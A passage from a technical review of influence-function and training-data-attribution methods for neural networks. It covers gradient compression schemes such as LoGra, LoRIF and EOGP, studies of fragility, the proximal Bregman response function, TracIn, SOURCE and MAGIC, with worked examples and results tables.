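More coordinates don't always improve TRAK. In Park and colleagues' tests, the LDS rose and then fell as $k$ increased. Hu and colleagues cite later experiments that trace this to an interaction between $k$ and the damping. A $k$ that is too small can also hide influential examples. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows that projection multiplies an example's influence on itself by a factor of order $k/p$, but multiplies the bound for unrelated examples by $\sqrt{k/p}$. If $k$ is a hundredth of $p$, an example's influence on itself falls about a hundredfold, while the bound for unrelated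 examples falls only tenfold.

### LoGra: projecting each layer from both sides

The random matrix itself can be too large. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 4,000 coordinates, it would take up 128 TB. Choe and colleagues avoid this with LoGra, which uses the same product structure as K-FAC. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of products $a\otimes\delta$, one for each token, and LoGra projects $a$ and $\delta$ separately before multiplying them:

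$$(P_A\otimes P_B)(a\otimes\delta)=(P_Aa)\otimes(P_B\delta).$$

In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, reducing each dimension of the gradient matrix to 64 shrinks the gradient from 16.8 million entries to 4,096. The two projection matrices together contain about 520,000 numbers, while a single matrix that projected the layer's whole gradient to the same size would contain 69 billion. For the 8-billion-parameter model, LoGra's projection matrices take up about 1 GB.

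LoGra computes the projected gradient without ever computing the full one. It attaches a small extra layer with its weights set to zero, so the model's outputs stay the same, and the gradient for those weights is the projected gradient. Each layer has its own small curvature matrix, so LoGra ignores curvature between layers, as K-FAC does. On Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of data, Choe and colleagues reported up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and a fivefold reduction in GPU memory.

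The two-sided structure makes the projection less accurate for a given $k$. Each side has to meet its own error target, so Hu and colleagues' bound on $k$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving the error can require 16 times as many coordinates instead of 4.

*GraSS* (2025) also reduces the computation, but by discarding most of the gradient's entries and applying a sparse random projection to the rest. When it chose the entries at random, it compressed the gradients of a ResNet-9 image classifier to 8,192 coordinates in 0.4 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for a standard fast projection. The LDS fell only from 0.475 to 0.455. Keeping 8,192 random entries with no projection took 0.13 seconds, but the LDS fell to 0.424.

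### Whether the flat directions matter

LoGra's projection matrices can be random, or they can keep the leading eigenvectors of the two K-FAC factors, which favours high-curvature directions. Choe and colleagues defend the eigenvector option with an argument about damping. If the curvature matrix is an average of squared gradients, the typical squared gradient along a direction equals the curvature there. Gradients are therefore small in flat directions, which offsets the large inverse curvature. With damping $\lambda$, a direction with curvature $\sigma$ contributes about $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$ to a typical example's self-influence. If $\lambda = 0.1$, the contribution is 0.91 for a curvature of 1 and 0.01 for a curvature of 0.001, so leaving out the flat direction seems harmless.

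But there can be many flat directions. In the example with 1,010 directions, the 10 steep ones contribute 9.1 in total and the 1,000 flat ones contribute 9.9. With a damping of 0.001, the flat ones contribute 500.

Wang and colleagues found that their LDS fell when they left out the flat directions, and they warn that LoGra and Arnoldi iteration may discard these directions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with their own theory, which guarantees only that the projected score is close to the damped score, not that the damped score predicts retraining. Increasing $\lambda$ makes the projection more accurate but removes more of the curvature information from the score.

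In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the highest LDS typically came from an intermediate damping $\lambda$ rather than the one with the smallest projection error. They recommend first choosing $\lambda$ by its LDS on a small validation set, with a large $k$, and then setting $k$ from the effective dimension at that $\lambda$. Computing an LDS requires retrained models, so this procedure isn't practical for the largest networks. Wang and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks with very little damping, and the flat directions may matter less in a large language model with stronger damping.

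### LoRIF: low-rank storage

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, found that LoGra's accuracy keeps improving as $k$ grows. But storage grows in proportion to $k$ and each layer's curvature matrix grows with $k^2$, so LoRIF reduces both.

A layer's projected gradient is itself a matrix, 64 by 64 in the example above. LoRIF stores it as a product of two thin matrices of rank $c$. At rank 1, that takes 128 numbers instead of 4,096. For the curvature, LoRIF keeps only the $r$ steepest directions $v_j$ of the projected training gradients and uses

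$$\frac1\lambda\Big(I-\sum_{j=1}^r\frac{\sigma_j}{\sigma_j+\lambda}\,v_jv_j^\top\Big)$$

as the inverse. Arnoldi iteration drops the remaining directions entirely. LoRIF keeps them but treats them as having no curvature, so their multiplier is $1/\lambda$. It still loses whatever the projection removed and whatever doesn't fit in the rank-$c$ product.

Li and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-2 with about 233,000 training examples and 487 queries. The table gives storage in GiB, a unit about 7% larger than a gigabyte.

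| Method | LDS | Storage | Time for all queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, recomputing the gradients | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| Projected gradients, no curvature | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 seconds |
| LoGra, large $k$ | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 32 | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 seconds |
| LoGra, smaller $k$ | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 seconds |
| LoRIF, rank 1 | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 seconds |

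Leaving out curvature lowered the LDS from 0.312 to 0.058 with the same storage. At large $k$, LoGra spent 96% of its time loading gradients from disk. The rank-1 version of LoRIF nearly matched the smaller LoGra run with about a ninth of the storage, because it can use 16 times as many coordinates. At fixed storage, increasing $k$ helped more than increasing the rank. None of the compressed methods reached the accuracy of EK-FAC.

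Li and colleagues also tested single deletions directly, removing 50 of the 1,024 examples in a GPT-2 task one at a time and using 50 random seeds. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects averaged 0.40 for LoRIF and 0.36 for LoGra.

Retraining models with 7 and 70 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues took one extra training step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the query's text rose. On the 70-billion-parameter model, with 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, the rise was 0.39% for LoRIF and 0.18% for LoGra, and LoRIF used less storage. This test measures the effect of training on an example once more, which can differ from the effect of never having trained on it. LoRIF still needs one gradient pass over the data to build the store.

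### EOGP: one bit per coordinate

Heo and colleagues start from the question of what to store when future queries are unknown. Their method is called eigenbasis-corrected one-bit gradient projection (EOGP). It splits the inverse between the two gradients:

$$g_q^\top H_\lambda^{-1}g_i=\big(H_\lambda^{-1/2}g_q\big)^\top\big(H_\lambda^{-1/2}g_i\big),$$

where $H_\lambda$ is the damped Gauss-Newton matrix. With EK-FAC's eigenvectors, multiplying by $H_\lambda^{-1/2}$ only means dividing each coordinate by $\sqrt{\sigma+\lambda}$. The curvature is then already part of the stored vectors, and no matrix remains to invert after compression.

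They prove that the best $k$ coordinates to store are the leading principal components of the rescaled training gradients, the directions along which these gradients are largest on average. This choice minimizes the worst-case error over all queries up to a fixed size, averaged over the training examples. Query size is measured after rescaling, so a query within this limit can have only a small gradient in flat directions.

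Finding principal components among billions of coordinates would take too much computation, so EOGP works layer by layer in two stages. For the larger models, it first keeps the 262,144 EK-FAC directions with the largest eigenvalues in each layer, then finds the principal components (usually a few thousand) within them. Unlike the eigenvalue correction in EK-FAC, the second stage can rotate the directions. EOGP loses the flattest EK-FAC directions in the first stage and the weaker components in the second.

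Finally, EOGP replaces each coordinate with its sign and stores one scale per layer, the average absolute value. The coordinates $(0.9,-1.1,1.0,-0.2)$ become $0.8\times(1,-1,1,-1)$. The query stays at full precision. For a query with coordinates $(1,-1,1,0)$, the dot product changes from 3.0 to 2.4. Each sign takes one bit, so the same storage holds about 16 times as many coordinates as it would with 16-bit numbers.

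On GPT-2, where an uncompressed gradient takes up 162 MB, EOGP had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGra, GraSS and LoRIF had with 1,536 KB. With 384 KB, its LDS was close to that of uncompressed K-FAC.

One-bit storage works less well with other projections. At 96 KB, the median correlation between one-bit and 16-bit scores was 0.92 for EOGP but 0.09 for LoGra with random projections. Heo and colleagues suggest that rescaling by the curvature makes the coordinates more similar in size, so keeping only their signs loses less information.

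For a language model with 32 billion parameters, EOGP reduced each gradient from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB, a factor of roughly 540,000. But the projection matrices, which all the examples share, take up 481 GB. A million compressed gradients would take up 116 GB, so the matrices would need about four times as much storage as the gradients. With 100 million examples, the matrices would add only about 4% to the storage needed for the gradients.

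Compressing the gradients still requires a first pass over the data. Building the store took 0.25 seconds per example on one B200 graphics processor. At that speed, a million examples would take about three days and 100 million would take more than nine months.

### EK-FAC as the yardstick for larger models

Heo and colleagues compared EOGP with retraining only for GPT-2. For the models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, they measured agreement with the rankings from uncompressed EK-FAC instead. EOGP agreed more closely with those rankings than the other compression methods did at the same storage, and with less than 16 KB per example it was competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much.

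They accepted agreement with EK-FAC as the yardstick because retraining required too much compute, EK-FAC had done best among the scalable methods on GPT-2, and GPT-2 configurations that agreed more closely with it tended to have a higher LDS. But nearly all of the 28 configurations were compressed. The correlation therefore mainly shows that compression lowers the LDS when it changes EK-FAC's ranking, not that the ranking is accurate at 32 billion parameters.

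EOGP might also have an unfair advantage, because it uses the same curvature estimate as the EK-FAC scores it is judged against. To test this, Heo and colleagues gave LoGra and GraSS the same EK-FAC rescaling on a 7-billion-parameter model. EOGP still agreed with EK-FAC much more closely, and the rescaled versions of LoGra and GraSS generally did worse than the originals. The shared curvature estimate alone therefore doesn't explain EOGP's advantage.

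The test also ranked only 1,000 candidate examples per query, whereas a search through real training data would have to find the top 20 among millions. A method would also score lower wherever it corrected an error in EK-FAC. ASTRA, which predicted retraining better than EK-FAC in most of Wang and colleagues' tests, would therefore count as less accurate by this measure.

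## What influence functions estimate in neural networks

Better solvers and compression approximate the formula's score more accurately, but even an exact score may not predict the effect of retraining, because neural networks violate most of the derivation's assumptions.

### How networks break the derivation

A network's loss usually has many minima. Some give the same outputs, such as those we get by swapping two hidden units along with their weights, while others give different outputs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out that the formula doesn't need a convex loss. At any local minimum with positive curvature in every direction, it predicts how that minimum shifts. But a network retrained from new random weights may reach a different minimum, and the formula can't predict which one.

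Minima can also form a continuous curve, which makes the Hessian singular. The earlier two-weight network, with output $ab$ and a target of 5, fits perfectly whenever $ab=5$. At $a=2$ and $b=2.5$, its Hessian has eigenvalues of 10.25 and 0, so it has no inverse and the derivative isn't unique.

If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, the parameters are not at a minimum, because the loss curves downwards along the corresponding eigenvector. The inverse may still exist, but it reverses the sign of that direction's contribution to the influence score. An example's influence on itself can then be negative, which would mean that training on the example made the model worse at it.

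Stopping training early leaves an average gradient $\bar g$ that isn't zero. A Newton step towards the minimum without $z_i$ then changes the parameters by about

$$-H^{-1}\bar g+\frac1nH^{-1}g_i.$$

If training stopped before convergence, deleting a point and continuing to train changes the fit both because the point is gone and because training has run for longer. The influence estimate includes only the effect of deleting the point. Suppose we fit the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 but stop training at 3 instead of 4. If we delete the 10 and continue to convergence, the fit falls by 0.5, to 2.5. If we keep the 10, it rises to 4, so deleting the 10 changes the final fit by −1.5. The influence estimate at 3 is −1.4, which is much closer to −1.5 than to the observed change of −0.5.

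Finally, the initial weights and the order of the data vary randomly between training runs. Two runs on the same data therefore give different models, so there is no single refit for the formula to predict.

### What damping changes

Damping makes the Hessian invertible, but the score then estimates the result of a different refit:

$$\arg\min_\theta\Big\{\frac1n\sum_{j\neq i}L(z_j,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2\Big\}.$$

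The last term is a damping penalty that pulls the parameters towards the fitted values $\hat\theta$ and affects only the refit. Its second derivative is $\lambda$ in every direction, so the estimated change becomes $\frac1n(H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_i$. An ordinary penalty on large weights instead pulls the parameters towards zero and affects the original fit.

Damping can change the sign of a score. In the earlier two-parameter example, with curvatures of 10 and 0.1, the undamped score was −0.4. With a damping of 0.1 it is −0.15, and with a damping of 1 it is +0.05. Each sign is correct for its own refit, because the training example is harmful if the parameters can move freely and helpful if the penalty keeps them close to their original values.

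When the Hessian has negative eigenvalues, the damping needs to exceed the size of the most negative one by more than a small margin. If that eigenvalue is −0.009, a damping of 0.01 raises it to 0.001, so the inverse multiplies any component along that eigenvector by 1,000.

### Are influence functions fragile?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence scores with retraining on progressively larger networks. They began with the iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The networks they trained on it were small enough for them to invert the Hessian exactly. They deleted one training flower at a time, continued training from the fitted weights for 7,500 steps, and recorded the change in loss for the test flower with the highest loss.

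For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on squared weights) and 0.51 without it. Increasing the width from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation also fell considerably in networks with eight layers, where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was higher. Replacing the exact inverse with LiSSA made only a small difference, so the solver wasn't the main cause of the low correlations.

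For larger networks, the 40 training images with the most influence on a query were removed one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, in that order. The hardest query is the test image with the highest loss, and the median query is the one with the median loss.

| Network | Hardest query | Median query | Hardest query, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
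| Small convolutional network | 0.87 / – | 0.82 / – | 0.35 / – |
| LeNet | 0.51 / 0.69 | 0.29 / 0.46 | 0.12 / 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 / 0.63 | 0.18 / 0.63 | 0.31 / 0.73 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 / 0.42 | 0.35 / 0.26 | 0.11 / 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 / 0.36 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.13 / 0.14 |

The smallest network, similar to the one that Koh and Liang tested, did well with weight decay. But in a separate test on a tenth of the digits, its correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries and dropped sharply for training images with low influence scores. On CIFAR-10, VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without weight decay. With only 40 images, unrelated rankings can easily have a correlation of 0.3 by chance, so many of the smaller differences in the table mean little.

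On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both queries tested. But Basu and colleagues also trained the original model for two more epochs without deleting any images, and the loss on one query fell by 0.68. Deleting one image in 1.2 million would probably have a far smaller effect, so the actual changes they measured may mostly reflect longer training.

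Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. However, they retrained only the last layer and computed influence scores for that layer alone. Training only the last layer is a convex problem, so their test was less likely to show an effect of depth.

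They also criticised the way researchers validate the scores. In one comparison, the predicted and actual changes had a rank correlation of about 0.85 in both networks, but the predictions were close in the first and far off in the second. They also saw a problem with continuing training from the fitted weights after a deletion. On iris, the query's loss settled smoothly, but on MNIST it jumped around, which suggested that the network had left its original minimum. Basu and colleagues had found that retraining from scratch gave similar correlations, so the two groups disagree about how much this shortcut matters.

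The reply doesn't show that influence functions work in larger networks. When Epifano and colleagues tested networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply as the number of parameters grew. They couldn't determine whether the scores or the validation caused this.

### Five sources of disagreement

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the cause by changing one thing at a time between retraining from scratch and the influence estimate:

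- The warm-start gap comes from continuing from the fitted parameters instead of the original random weights.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the damping penalty.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with one that the current parameters already minimise.
- The linearisation error comes from replacing the network and the loss with local approximations.
- The solver error comes from using LiSSA instead of an exact solution.

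For each network, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and trained a model at each stage. They then measured how far the outputs on the training data moved from one stage to the next. The table gives the average distances, which are comparable within a row but not between rows because the models have different kinds of output.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
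|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Network with two hidden layers, clothing images | 2.97 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.94 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, text | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

In every network, the first three gaps were much larger than the last two errors. The gaps are differences between the quantities being estimated, whereas the errors come from using linearisation and an approximate solver to estimate the last of those quantities. The solver error is small here partly because a damping of 0.001 to 0.01 makes the equation easier to solve. The later ASTRA results showed that accurate solvers can still improve predictions of retraining.

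These distances don't measure how much information about the deleted example each gap removes. For instance, much of the non-convergence gap is the effect of longer training, which would be similar whichever example we deleted, so the gap could be large and still leave the ranking of the examples unchanged.

Bae and colleagues also varied the settings for one network. Longer training reduced the non-convergence gap, and weight decay reduced all five components. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but increased the proximity gap. Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relationship with depth. Removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap.

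### The proximal Bregman response function

The first three changes together define a new target for influence functions, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters where training stopped, whether or not they are a minimum. As before, $u_j(\theta)$ is the network's output on example $j$ and $\ell_j$ is the loss as a function of that output. For the removal of $z_i$, the PBRF is

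$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^nD_j\big(u_j(\theta),u_j(\hat\theta)\big)-\frac1nL(z_i,\theta)+\frac\lambda2\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2,$$

where

$$D_j(u,u')=\ell_j(u)-\ell_j(u')-\nabla\ell_j(u')^\top(u-u').$$

$D_j$ is a Bregman divergence, the height of the loss at $u$ above its tangent at $u'$. If the loss is convex in the outputs, $D_j$ is never negative, and it is zero when the outputs haven't changed. For half the squared error it is $\tfrac12\|u-u'\|^2$, which does not depend on the original target. For squared error and cross-entropy, minimising the first term is the same as training the network to reproduce its own current predictions.

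The PBRF therefore describes how the model would change if we pushed it to do worse on one example while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values. In the example of the mean, where training stopped at 3, the undamped PBRF for removing the 10 is 1.25, a fall of 1.75. This is a poor estimate of the actual refit, which is 2.5, but the change of −1.75 is fairly close to −1.5, the change from deleting the 10 when both models are fully trained.

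The PBRF also gives the Gauss-Newton matrix a new justification. The derivative of $D_j$ with respect to the parameters is

$$J_j(\theta)^\top\big[\nabla\ell_j(u_j(\theta))-\nabla\ell_j(u_j(\hat\theta))\big].$$

When we differentiate again, the network's second derivatives are multiplied by the bracket, which is zero at $\hat\theta$, so only the Gauss-Newton part remains. The Hessian of the new objective, before we remove any training example, is therefore exactly $G+\lambda I$. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, completes the derivation with the implicit function theorem. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), the damped Gauss-Newton score here is the exact influence for a different object, rather than an approximation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same interpretation for language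 models.

On MNIST, influence estimates for a network with two hidden layers had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the PBRF, 0.35 with retraining from the fitted weights and 0.01 with retraining from scratch. For ResNet-20, the correlations were 0.76, 0.09 and −0.06. The high correlations with the PBRF show that the calculation works as intended, but they aren't independent evidence that the scores are useful, because the PBRF was built to match the formula.

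### Does the PBRF help someone who wants to know about removal?

Whether the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) is good enough depends on its use, and it is good enough for finding mislabelled data. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the training digits and ranked the examples by their influence on themselves. The top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions did about as well as the PBRF.

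Influence scores are also useful for separating the effect of a deletion from the effect of longer training. In another test, Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the fitted weights, once with all the data and once without the example, and took the difference between the two runs. Across four datasets, the rank correlation between this difference and the influence scores was 0.52 to 0.75. It was only −0.14 to 0.57 when they compared the scores with the second run alone. The test measures the effect of actually removing an example, but only from a network that has already learned from it.

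A company that has to delete someone's data may instead want to know how a model trained from scratch without it would behave. Bae and colleagues' results offer little support for using influence functions to predict this. On MNIST, the rank correlations with retraining from scratch ranged from −0.08 to 0.12 across five networks. The PBRF also depends on the damping $\lambda$, as the sign change in the two-parameter example showed, and its definition doesn't determine which $\lambda$ best predicts retraining.

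But those low correlations come from comparing each estimate with a single retrained model, so they may be partly due to the training noise that also limits the linear datamodeling score.

### Predicting a distribution of models

Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of models. The goal of distributional training data attribution is to predict how this distribution would shift if we removed an example. We can measure the shift by the change in an output's mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far we have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The linear datamodeling score averages over repeated runs, so it already tests predictions of the mean.

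Suppose deleting an example moves the average output by a tenth of the standard deviation between runs. With 800 runs on the full data and 800 without the example, the difference between the averages would be only twice its standard error.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete and tested predictions of how removing a single training example would change the results. With few random seeds, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was close to zero. As they increased the number of seeds into the hundreds, the correlation between the average predicted and average actual effects approached 0.9. They conclude that leave-one-out effects are noisy rather than unpredictable. However, they made the predictions in this test by differentiating through the training run, so the result is only indirect evidence for influence functions.

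To predict a distribution with influence functions, we train several models on the full data and shift each one's parameters by its own estimate, $\frac1nH^{-1}g_i$. Suppose three runs give outputs of 1, 2 and 3, with predicted changes of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. The mean stays at 2, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.5, so comparing only the means would miss the example's predicted effect.

This changes which data count as influential. In the concrete experiment, Mlodozeniec and colleagues ranked random subsets of the data by their actual effect on the mean and, separately, on the variance. Only 8% of the subsets in the top tenth of one ranking were also in the top tenth of the other. Influence functions identified digits whose removal reduced the variance between runs, but in a broader comparison only differentiating through training predicted changes in variance well.

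Predicting a distribution also requires estimating the size of the change correctly, and EK-FAC can be off by a large factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct this without retraining. They multiply training gradients by the true Hessian and then by the approximate inverse, and choose the single scaling factor that best recovers the original gradients.

### Influence functions as the limit of training

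Influence functions reappear in this framework because training gradually solves the same equation as LiSSA. Let $r_t$ be the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change as we reduce the weight of $z_i$. For gradient descent on all the data with step size $\alpha$, differentiating the update gives

$$r_{t+1}=r_t-\alpha\big(H_tr_t-g_{i,t}\big),$$

where $H_t$ and $g_{i,t}$ are the Hessian and the example's gradient at step $t$. Each step carries forward the effect of earlier ones and adds the example's current gradient. Once the parameters settle, $H_t$ and $g_{i,t}$ stop changing, and $r_t$ stops changing only when $Hr=g_i$. If $H$ is invertible, the solution is $H^{-1}g_i$, the influence function.

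Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a version of this for stochastic gradient descent without assuming a convex loss or a unique minimum. If training converges to a local minimum, the response converges to $H^+g_i$ plus a component along the flat directions. The pseudoinverse $H^+$ inverts the nonzero curvatures and maps the flat directions to zero. If training converges to a saddle point instead, they expect the response to grow without limit.

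The flat component depends on the path that training took, so the formula can't recover it. This doesn't matter in the two-weight network, because at $a=2$ and $b=2.5$ the flat direction raises one weight and lowers the other so that $ab$ stays the same to first order, and the predictions hardly change. In the concrete experiment, too, the gradient of the query's output had only a tiny component along flat directions.

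The theorem also requires step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate and training that approaches the minimum fast enough. The example's gradient must have no component along flat directions at the minimum, and the nonzero curvatures can't be arbitrarily close to zero. In the concrete experiment, the changes predicted by the two methods reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training, and they agreed more closely with smaller steps. This confirms that influence functions can approximate the derivative of a training run in a small network, but not that either method predicts retraining in a large one.

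A second theorem assumes that the parameters are drawn from a Boltzmann distribution instead of produced by training. This distribution gives each set of parameters a probability proportional to $e^{-\beta F(\theta)}$, where $F$ is the average loss. As $\beta$ grows, the probability concentrates on the global minima. If the removed example's loss is the same at all of these minima, and some other conditions hold, shifting each model's parameters by its influence estimate is the best small adjustment for reproducing the distribution without the example. The distribution of parameters under stochastic gradient descent with suitable added noise approaches a Boltzmann distribution, but under ordinary training it only resembles one.

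Training of most large networks stops well before the limit in the first theorem. If the Hessian and the example's gradient stayed constant, the response after $J$ steps would be LiSSA's truncated series, with its hidden damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. Influence estimates with damping near this value could therefore predict the effect of removing an example better than undamped estimates. This may be one reason Hu and colleagues found the highest linear datamodeling scores at intermediate values of $\lambda$. The argument is weakest early in training, when the Hessian changes quickly.

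## Methods that avoid inverting the Hessian

A neural network's Hessian is often singular, and a good approximation to its inverse takes a lot of computation. Some attribution methods leave the inverse out. Others recover its effect from the training run or from random changes to the parameters. One model design allows exact removal of data after training.

### Gradient products and TracIn

The simplest substitute for $H^{-1}$ is the identity matrix, which reduces the influence score to the product $g_q^\top g_i$. This takes one gradient per example and no solver. The damped score approaches the same product, up to a constant factor, when $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature. But ignoring curvature can reverse a score's sign, and in Li and colleagues' test on GPT-2 it sharply lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

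TracIn, a method from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, uses gradient products from the whole training run. A step of stochastic gradient descent on $z_i$ with step size $\alpha$ changes the parameters by $-\alpha g_i$, so the query's loss falls by about $\alpha\,g_q^\top g_i$. TracIn adds up these falls over all the steps that used $z_i$. The practical version evaluates the gradients only at a set $C$ of saved checkpoints:

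$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i,z_q)=\sum_{t\in C}\alpha_t\,g_q(\theta_t)^\top g_i(\theta_t).$$

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) points out that this formula assumes training uses every example once between checkpoints. The computation grows with the number of checkpoints, and Pruthi and colleagues reduce it by using only some of the network's layers.

If each training step uses a single example, the exact drops in the query's loss at each step add up to its total drop over training, so TracIn divides that total among the examples. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, calls this setting unrealistic because training on one example at a time would be far too slow. It also notes that TracIn treats the training set as fixed and tracks how the model changes during training, whereas most other methods estimate the effect of changing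 the training set.

TracIn can rank an example as helpful even when leaving it out would lower the query's final loss. Suppose we estimate the mean of 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4 by starting at 0 and taking one step of size 0.5 on each number in that order. The query is 3, and the loss is half the squared error. The step on the 10 moves the estimate to 5 and lowers the query's loss from 4.5 to 2, a larger fall than any other step produces. The gradient product overestimates this fall as 15 because the step is much too long for a linear approximation. The run ends at 3.375, where the query's loss is 0.070. If we skip the 10, it ends at 3.0625, where the loss is 0.002. The 10 was therefore slightly harmful, although TracIn ranks it as the most helpful example.

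### SOURCE: differentiating through training in segments

TracIn gets the wrong sign because it doesn't account for later steps shrinking the effect of earlier ones. The first step on the 10 moves the estimate by 5, and each of the four later steps halves that difference, leaving $5/16=0.3125$, which is the gap between the two final estimates.

Unrolled differentiation calculates how much of an example's effect remains at the end of training by differentiating the final parameters with respect to the example's weight, through every training step. The previous section gave the recursion for gradient descent, $r_{t+1}=r_t-\alpha(H_tr_t-g_{i,t})$. The term $H_tr_t$, which TracIn leaves out, describes how later steps overwrite the example's earlier effect. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, the result reflects the step-size schedule and when training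 used the example. The method also doesn't require training to converge.

The exact calculation needs the parameters from every step. That paper's method, SOURCE, splits the run into a few segments. Wang and colleagues explain that it treats the Gauss-Newton matrix and the gradients as stationary and independent within each segment. Along a direction with curvature $\sigma$, a segment of $J$ steps then changes the response from $r$ to about

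$$(1-\alpha\sigma)^J\,r+\frac{1-(1-\alpha\sigma)^J}{\sigma}\,g_i.$$

The first term is what remains of the effect from earlier segments, and the second is what this segment adds. The second term has the same multiplier as LiSSA's truncated series. A single long segment therefore gives the ordinary influence estimate, and flat directions get less weight than the inverse Hessian gives them.

Suppose an example appears only in the first of two segments, each with 100 steps of size 0.1, and its gradient is 1 in every direction. Along a direction with curvature 1, the second segment reduces the example's effect from 1 to about 0.00003. Along a direction with curvature 0.01, the effect is 9.5 after the first segment and 8.6 after the second. The influence formula gives 1 for the first direction and 100 for the second, regardless of when the example appeared.

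SOURCE requires checkpoints from each segment and an estimate of the curvature there, which EK-FAC or ASTRA can provide. It doesn't assume convergence, but it still has to approximate a curvature matrix. It also ignores any changes in curvature or gradients within a segment.

### MAGIC: exact derivatives from replayed training

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative through training without SOURCE's approximations. It starts with the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters and works backwards through training. At each step it reloads the parameters and the batch, calculates how the weight of each example in the batch affected the query's loss through that step, and passes the gradient back to the previous step. One backward pass gives the scores of all training examples for one query.

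Storing the parameters from every step would take too much memory. The REPLAY algorithm, from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), keeps only about $\log T$ sets of parameters for a run of $T$ steps and recomputes the others, which takes on the order of $T\log T$ training steps. That paper applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom say that in practice one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

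They tested MAGIC by removing a random 1% of the training data and retraining. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, while TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when they removed more data, because it extrapolates from a derivative at the original weights.

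The retrained models in this test had the same initial weights and data order as the original. This removes the training noise that limits other tests, so MAGIC's scores are not directly comparable with the LDS values in earlier sections. TRAK and EK-FAC are designed to predict the average over training runs, so part of their disadvantage comes from being tested on a different target. To predict that average with MAGIC, we would have to repeat the calculation for several seeds and average the results.

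The derivative is useful only if small changes in the weights have regular effects on the trained model. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, and finding a variant that does can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point is often enough. The scores then omit the influence of the data used in those steps.

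The computation also grows with the number of queries. Explaining 500 predictions takes 500 replays, or as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 training runs. This isn't a problem when there is only one quantity to explain. *GUILD* (2026), a method for choosing robot training data, uses MAGIC to estimate how each recorded demonstration affects a single performance measure.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, which is designed to use fewer replays. Differentiation is linear, so one replay for a weighted combination of queries returns the same combination of their scores. SPELL chooses a limited number of combinations and estimates each query's scores from the results. Each replay requires one extra forward pass through training. The table gives SPELL's LDS for 500 queries, with 1% and 5% of the data removed. The last row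 uses a separate replay for each query, as MAGIC does.

| Replays | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 (1% / 5%) | Language model with 92 million parameters (1% / 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.39 |
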